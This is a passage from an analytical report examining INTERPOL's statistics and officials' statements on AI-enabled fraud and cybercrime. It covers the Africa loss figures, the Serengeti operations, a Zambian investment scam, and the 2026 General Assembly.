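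INTERPOL found that 33 per cent of agencies use AI to detect threats and 31 per cent use it for digital forensics and to analyse public information, while most still work by hand. About 94 per cent of agencies say they don't have enough digital forensics tools, and many cybercrime units have fewer than ten people. Some countries' cybercrime laws don't cover making deepfakes.

This affects the survey's answers about AI. Officers without training will miss a lot of AI-made text and some AI-made images, which makes AI look rarer than it is. They may also blame AI for an unusually polished email that a person wrote. The first error is probably more common, but the survey can't show by how much. INTERPOL recommends yearly training on AI threats for all police officers, prosecutors and judges. That should also improve later surveys, although reported AI cases would then rise even if criminals'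 behaviour stayed the same.

### The losses of $192 million and $484 million

According to INTERPOL, reported losses from cybercrime in Africa rose from USD 192 million in 2024 to USD 484 million in 2025, and the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. In the report, INTERPOL attributes the increase in victims primarily to AI-facilitated scams, password theft and automated social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or money). In the press release, it gives the same reasons for the increase in losses.

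The $484 million figure doesn't appear to be the total for Africa. In the same paragraph of the report, INTERPOL cites estimates that cybercrime did at least USD 5 billion of direct damage on the continent in 2025, about ten times as much. INTERPOL says that national data are inconsistent and that many victims don't report, which may account for part of the gap, but the smaller figure has a more specific origin.

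INTERPOL's footnote for the losses cites Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025), a worldwide review of cyberthreats that mostly covers the year to June 2025. When Microsoft presented that report to African readers, it gave the same loss and victim figures but credited them to the World Economic Forum, and it didn't attribute the increase to AI. The Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas Impact Report 2025* (2025), which describes a project that maps criminal networks, gives the figures as the results of two police operations, Serengeti and Serengeti 2.0, and cites INTERPOL as the source.

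The numbers appear to have passed from INTERPOL to the World Economic Forum, then to Microsoft and back to INTERPOL. Along the way, the results of two operations came to be presented as losses across Africa. The way the numbers were shortened is further evidence of copying. Microsoft and INTERPOL's African report both give $192 million, $484 million and 87,000 victims, while normal rounding would give $193 million, $485 million and 88,000.

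| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 without the Zambian investment scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses in INTERPOL's African report | $192 million | $484 million | – |
| Losses linked to the Serengeti operations | $192,976,558 | $484,965,199 | about $185 million |
| Victims in INTERPOL's African report | 35,000 | 87,000 | – |
| Victims linked to the Serengeti operations | 35,224 | 87,858 | about 23,000 |

The loss total for a police operation depends on which cases officers choose and how well they investigate them, so it isn't a measure of a year's crime. Uncovering one very large fraud raises the total, even in a year when crime falls. According to INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024), police in 19 African countries carried out Operation Serengeti between 2 September and 31 October 2024. Their cases were linked to nearly USD 193 million in losses "worldwide", so some of the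 money may have come from victims outside Africa. One group, which ran a virtual casino in Angola, mainly targeted Brazilian and Nigerian gamblers. Serengeti 2.0 ran from June to August 2025 in 18 African countries and the United Kingdom, according to INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025). New Lines Magazine's *Africa's Cybercrime Reckoning* correctly describes that operation's total as losses linked to the networks it disrupted.

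The 2026 report also appears to describe Serengeti 2.0 incorrectly. In it, INTERPOL dates the operation to early 2025, places it in Angola, South Africa and Uganda, and counts 120 arrests. When the operation ended, however, INTERPOL announced 1,209 arrests and didn't list Uganda among the participants. INTERPOL seems to have used the lower number in its August 2026 press release, where it credits four operations with "more than 1,500 arrests". The four operations total 1,605 arrests if Serengeti 2.0 is counted as 120, and 2,694 if it is counted as 1,209.

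### One investment scam in Zambia

One case accounts for the whole $292 million increase in losses between the two operations. During Serengeti 2.0, in 2025, Zambian authorities broke up an online investment fraud in which 65,000 victims had lost an estimated $300 million. Without that case, the 2025 operation would have found about $185 million in losses and 23,000 victims, compared with $193 million and 35,000 the year before.

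This subtraction shows that the claim about AI depends on the Zambian case. If AI was the main reason that losses and victims more than doubled, it must have been important in that fraud. The subtraction doesn't show that African cybercrime fell, because it unfairly removes the largest case from one year and not the other, and nobody could measure a trend from two police operations anyway.

INTERPOL hasn't attributed the Zambian fraud to AI in either of its accounts. In its August 2025 announcement, INTERPOL says the scammers ran extensive advertising campaigns that promised high returns on cryptocurrency, then told people to download several apps to invest. Police arrested 15 people, seized evidence that included domains, phone numbers and bank accounts, and kept looking for accomplices abroad. In the 2026 report, INTERPOL mentions the case again, this time with 60,000 victims, directly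 after discussing fake platforms that advertised with deepfakes. It doesn't say that the Zambian group used deepfakes. The group may have used AI to write its advertisements, make its videos or answer investors' questions, all of which AI could easily have done by 2025. Investigators would have to find proof of this in the evidence they seized before anyone could attribute the $300 million fraud to AI.

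## What Secretaries General Stock and Urquiza have warned

INTERPOL's Secretaries General have warned ministers, police chiefs and the press about criminals' use of AI. In 2024, Jürgen Stock mostly warned of what AI could do for fraudsters. Valdecy Urquiza has since said that AI is already helping to turn fraud into an industry. Both named AI as one cause among several, and most of the measures they asked governments to take would help against any kind of fraud.

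### Stock in London and Glasgow

In London on 11 March 2024, Stock called financial fraud in general an "epidemic" and blamed it on changes in technology and the growth of organized crime. He mentioned AI only when talking about the future, saying that as AI and cryptocurrencies developed, things were "only going to get worse without urgent action". This forecast would be hard to test even with good statistics, because he didn't say how much worse fraud would get, or how soon.

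According to INTERPOL, Stock asked countries to deny fraudsters safe havens, make information sharing across borders and sectors routine, encourage victims to report, and invest in police training. If more victims report, recorded fraud will rise even if the number of crimes stays the same, so a government that followed Stock's advice could appear to confirm his forecast.

Stock raised AI again on 4 November 2024, in his last speech to the General Assembly, the yearly meeting of member countries that governs INTERPOL. In *Secretary General's Address* (2024), he said police faced an adversary who could use "new tools like AI to supercharge their frauds". He gave no cases or figures, and his next sentence was about synthetic drugs. He spent longer on what AI could do for the police. INTERPOL was already using machine learning to spot anomalies in its data systems and translating police messages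 automatically, and it planned to use AI in its database for identifying sexually abused children.

Stock ended the speech with three lessons from his ten years in office, none of them about AI. He wanted countries to use the INTERPOL services they already had, stop building rival structures for police cooperation, and keep politics out of policing. A threat that no country can handle alone also strengthens the case for INTERPOL, which he told the delegates was "under-utilised". He was speaking as an advocate for the organisation as well as a policeman, though that doesn't make his warning wrong.

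### Urquiza in Vienna and Lianyungang

Urquiza took over three days later (INTERPOL, 2024). According to INTERPOL, when the United Nations adopted its convention against cybercrime that December, he called cybercrime a "uniquely borderless threat" and welcomed the convention as a basis for closer cooperation. INTERPOL reported that he asked for better information sharing and coordinated action against scam centres at the 2025 General Assembly.

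Urquiza put more emphasis on AI in March 2026, when INTERPOL released its second fraud assessment. In a statement carried by Zawya, a business news site, he said that AI, cheap digital tools and closer collaboration among criminals were producing "the industrialisation of fraud".

Urquiza was describing how criminals organize their work now. The trade in ready-made fraud tools and the scam centres both fit the word "industrialisation" well. AI can't have started this process, because romance baiting was already spreading before ChatGPT brought language models to the general public in November 2022. AI may still have sped it up a great deal since then.

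The same month, INTERPOL and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime held the Global Fraud Summit in Vienna. It took place on 16 and 17 March, according to the United Nations, and drew some 1,400 delegates, according to the Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna*. Urquiza opened it by citing the 54 per cent rise in fraud-related Notices and Diffusions and global losses "close to half a trillion US dollars", according to the payments company Bottomline. The loss figure seems to be GASA's $442 billion, rounded up by 13 per cent. GASA also supported the summit, as did Amazon, Meta, TikTok and the governments of Canada, Singapore and the UK, according to the AMLP Forum.

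Urquiza also called fraud "a global security crisis", according to Vindobona's *UNODC and Interpol Start in Vienna the Fight Against Global Fraud Networks*. The label is partly a bid for attention and money, since governments tend to spend more on security threats than on crimes against consumers. Lord Hanson, a British Home Office minister, likewise called fraud one of the defining security issues of the age. The Wilson Center judged that the summit marked a shift in international policy, and the AMLP Forum reports that 44 countries pledged concrete actions there.

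Urquiza says more about victims than Stock, who focused on institutions. In his March statement, he said people lose their life savings, their dignity and sometimes their lives to fraud. In his foreword to the 2026 assessment, he called for a compassionate response to victims, which he said was essential to encourage reporting.

Most directly, he has asked police to use AI themselves. In remarks quoted by the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World, he said INTERPOL is helping police forces understand how criminals use AI and is developing tools for complex investigations.

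In September 2026, Urquiza spoke at a policing forum in Lianyungang, China. China Daily's *Call to boost global efforts against crime* (2026) reports his remarks at length without mentioning AI. He said fraud-related messages had risen by 55 per cent, one percentage point more than in INTERPOL's assessment. He credited Operation First Light, an international campaign against telecom and online fraud, with more than 11,000 arrests and more than $600 million identified or seized. He also welcomed a new anti-fraud alliance, which China had initiated and 46 countries had joined. He asked countries to pool resources, train their police better and make more use of new technologies. The newspaper may have left out remarks about AI, but his case for cooperation didn't depend on AI.

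### Watne on speed and scale

In an interview with CNBC on 1 October 2026, Bjørn Watne, INTERPOL's chief information security officer, made the narrower claim that AI mainly adds speed and scale to techniques criminals already use, according to RYT9's Thai account of the interview, *อินเตอร์โพลเตือน AI ทำให้ภัยคุกคามไซเบอร์รุนแรงขึ้น*. He said fraudsters can target many people at once, and better translation and more convincing online identities make them harder to recognize. Neal Jetton, INTERPOL's cybercrime director, had told CNA much the same in June, adding that criminals would always be able to adopt such technologies faster than police.

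This is compatible with what Urquiza said, since a factory also makes existing goods faster. It isn't reassuring, because a chatbot can multiply the number of victims without any new kind of crime. Suppose a fraudster can keep up 20 conversations a week by hand and steals from 2 per cent of the people he writes to, an average of 0.4 victims a week. With a chatbot he keeps up 200 conversations. Even if clumsier messages halve his success rate, he now has 2 victims a week, five times as many.

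If the techniques stay the same, though, many of the old defences should still work. A company that phones its supplier on a known number before changing bank details will catch a false request whether a person or a language model wrote it, though its staff may have to make that call more often. Watne advised companies to work out which assets matter most and who would want to steal or disrupt them, then choose defences that fit those attackers, rather than try to protect everything at once.

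Watne was especially worried about agentic AI. He feared that systems acting on a user's behalf would make mistakes, above all in cars and other machines that can injure people. That danger arises in ordinary use, so his concern doesn't support the claim in INTERPOL's fraud assessment that agents can run a fraud from start to finish.

### How widely criminals use AI

"Speed and scale" could describe a few gangs or nearly all of them. There are signs that gangs are using AI more. Discussions of deepfakes rose by 600 per cent between February and June 2024 on criminal forums and Telegram channels popular with Southeast Asian offenders, according to a Singapore Law Watch article on INTERPOL's cybercrime findings. But posts measure interest rather than use. One seller can advertise the same tool in fifty channels, and a gang that already uses it well has little reason to discuss it in public.

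Actual cases are better evidence. Singapore Law Watch reports that in March 2025, scammers on a Zoom call used deepfakes to pose as the chief executive and chief financial officer of a multinational company, and its finance director in Singapore lost more than S$670,000. The method closely resembles that of the USD 25.6 million video conference fraud INTERPOL described in 2024. So the earlier case wasn't a one-off, but two successes don't show how often criminals try this or how often they fail.

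Some of the evidence comes from outside the police. Anthropic's findings about its own users and Chainalysis's findings about scammers' payments make it hard to argue that criminal use of AI is rare or experimental, though neither company can say what percentage of all fraud involves AI.

Fraud can also be profitable without AI, as the false supplier email in Singapore and the SIM swaps in Kenya suggest. Police often can't tell whether a fraud involved AI, so such cases don't show that most fraud still works without it. Victim surveys have the same problem, because victims see the message but not how the criminal made it.

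A more direct test would be to take a random sample of fraud cases in which police seized phones and computers, and search the devices for chatbot accounts, saved prompts and cloned audio. Offenders delete evidence, so the result would be a minimum estimate of AI use. The sample would also leave out cases where police never found a suspect, which may well involve the more capable gangs.

### The General Assembly in Hong Kong

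AI-enabled crime and terrorism were on the agenda when the 94th General Assembly opened on 30 November 2026, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Hong Kong hosts INTERPOL General Assembly for the first time* (2026). Legal Daily's *通过多项决议加强合作应对人工智能衍生犯罪* (2026) reports that INTERPOL's specialists explained the threat to the press on the last day. Jetton said AI had made cybercrime easier to commit, and he expected cybercrime and fraud to increase as AI spread. INTERPOL's counter-terrorism director said terrorist groups could use AI for propaganda and recruitment, for example by mass-producing extremist images and videos.

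Both also described police using AI, and Legal Daily gives more detail. An international operation called Rapidstrike used a Hong Kong police system, Project RAPID, to help block phishing and fake websites. In a counter-terrorism operation, 11 countries used AI to process more than 100,000 images. They identified 6,000 images and 126 people as linked to terrorism, and discovered an extremist group that was recruiting young people online and planning to attack a school in Southeast Asia.

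The Assembly's most concrete decision on fraud was probably its unanimous vote to make the Silver Notice permanent, which INTERPOL (2026) announced on 1 December. Police use the notice to ask other countries about assets linked to a person's crimes, including fraud, corruption and drug trafficking. INTERPOL began testing it in January 2025. At that year's Assembly, 127 countries backed the pilot, none opposed it and four abstained, according to Red Notice Monitor.

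During the pilot, INTERPOL and its members issued more than 300 Silver Notices and Diffusions about assets worth USD 2.5 billion, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026). That averages about USD 8 million each, though a few very large cases could account for much of the total. The assets are under investigation, and police may recover far less.

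The Silver Notice is useful against AI-enabled fraud, although it isn't specific to AI. It works the same way whether a fraudster bought a villa with money from a chatbot scam or a telephone scam, and police don't have to show which he used.

Delegates addressed AI directly in a separate resolution on AI-enabled cybercrime and terrorism, which INTERPOL (2026) lists among the key outcomes. The closing account from Media OutReach Newswire gives the resolution's subject but not its terms. Jetton told reporters that INTERPOL's measures include using its own channels well and running operations against AI-assisted crime. The Assembly can encourage such work. INTERPOL's 2026 assessment also recommended making it a crime to clone a voice for fraud, which national legislatures would have to do because the Assembly can't.
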